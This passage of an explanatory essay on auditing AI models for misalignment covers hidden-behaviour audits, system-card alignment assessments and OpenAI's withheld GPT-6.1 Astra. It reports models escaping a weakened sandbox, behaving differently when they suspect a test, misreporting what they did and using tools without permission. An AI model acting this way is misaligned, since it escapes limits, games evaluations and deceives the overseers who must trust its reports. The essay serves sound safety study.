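The audit has roughly halved the risk. A company with better investigators and more time might do much better, but it would not know in advance that the model had exactly one fault.

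Sheshadri and colleagues also told every model in its system message that it was "PRISM-4", the fictional assistant they had attached the hidden behaviour to, so the investigator did not have to discover what would bring out that character. An auditor looking for conditional misalignment may not know which cue to use.

### Alignment assessments before release

Companies often publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic's cards include an alignment assessment, which looks for deception, dangerous actions and other misbehaviour. Part of the assessment is an automated audit, which for Claude Mythos Preview consisted of 2,300 sessions covering about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of the card.

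Anthropic's overall score for misaligned behaviour includes both a model's own deception and its cooperation with users' misuse. Studying what a model reverts to requires separating the two, because a model that deceives people unprompted has a misaligned default, while one that obeys a prompt to act as a villain is susceptible to assigned personas. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 separates them. Compared with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 took fewer risky actions on its own initiative and was less sycophantic, but it was slightly more susceptible to harmful system messages, a difference that an overall score could hide.

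Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes between misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and misalignment that depends on context. It claims that severe misalignment of the first kind is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Its reasons include experience with earlier models, an examination of the training process and the results of the alignment assessment. For misalignment that depends on context, it claims instead that the expected harm is low. Its stated limitations include the possibility that such misalignment is harder to find than expected.

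That caution is reasonable because ordinary tests can easily miss conditional misalignment. Experience with earlier models is also only as reliable as the tests developers used on them, and a problem those tests miss could go undetected in every generation.

#### Escaping a sandbox

Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, would break out of a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and gave the model more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which it could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the results.

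| Model | Scenarios in which it used files or credentials outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This is useful evidence about a default, because the temptation came from the task, not from a harmful character. The improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 is large, but Anthropic had earlier assessed Mythos 5 and found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. A model can do well across a broad audit and still misbehave often in a narrower set of situations.

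In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It cited greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. In its assessment of Mythos 5.2, it again rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low.

#### When a model suspects a test

Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

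Mythos 5.2's published escape rate of 3.1% could understate its rate in real work. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose it escaped in 1% of the scenarios it recognised as tests and 10% of the others. If it recognised 77% of all the scenarios as tests, its overall rate would be 3.1%, but its rate in real work that it did not mistake for a test would be 10%.

The published comparison gives some reason to doubt that test awareness explains the whole improvement. Opus 5.5 escaped almost as rarely as Mythos 5.2, although it said less often that it suspected a test. But a model can recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 describes that model's awareness of evaluation as significant and "not always verbalized".

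For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also used monitoring during training, transcripts of the model's use inside the company, studies of its activations, and tests by outside organisations. The internal transcripts are especially valuable here because they include work that nobody designed as a test. But they may not show a fault that appears only in situations the company's staff rarely encounter.

### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

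In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this could be unsafe.

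The decision concerned the model's own behaviour. The reports don't mention an assigned persona or a change over long conversations, so the decision is not evidence of drift. It does suggest that OpenAI found a fault in a model's default persona before release, which it had failed to do with GPT-4o. After that failure, OpenAI had promised to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch.

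Comparing GPT-6.1 Astra with an earlier model made the problem easier to identify, much as comparing checkpoints does. But OpenAI has not published how often GPT-6.1 Astra deceived its testers. Jain also described a trade-off, in which training a model to stay within its permissions can make it give up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up than the earlier model, so some of its overreach may have been a side effect of training it to be more persistent.

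According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI plans to investigate the cause of the behaviour and keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, with reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour. Unlike an instruction in the system message, this training would change the default itself.

### Auditing the character a model returns to

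Fraile Navarro's experiments identified where another persona replaced Paul's, but did not test whether the new persona would deceive its user or exceed its permissions. Alignment assessments test for such behaviour, but usually without reproducing a particular product's software and history. A developer of a personal agent needs both kinds of evidence about the same system.

The developer could test the agent's default persona by saving real conversations with the agent, removing the assigned persona's description partway through and continuing with the tools still connected. Asking the agent who it is would identify the character it had reverted to. Giving it chances to flatter the user, hide a mistake or use a password without permission would test whether that character was safe. Repeating the trials with the description left in place would show which protections came from the system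 message and which from the model's training.
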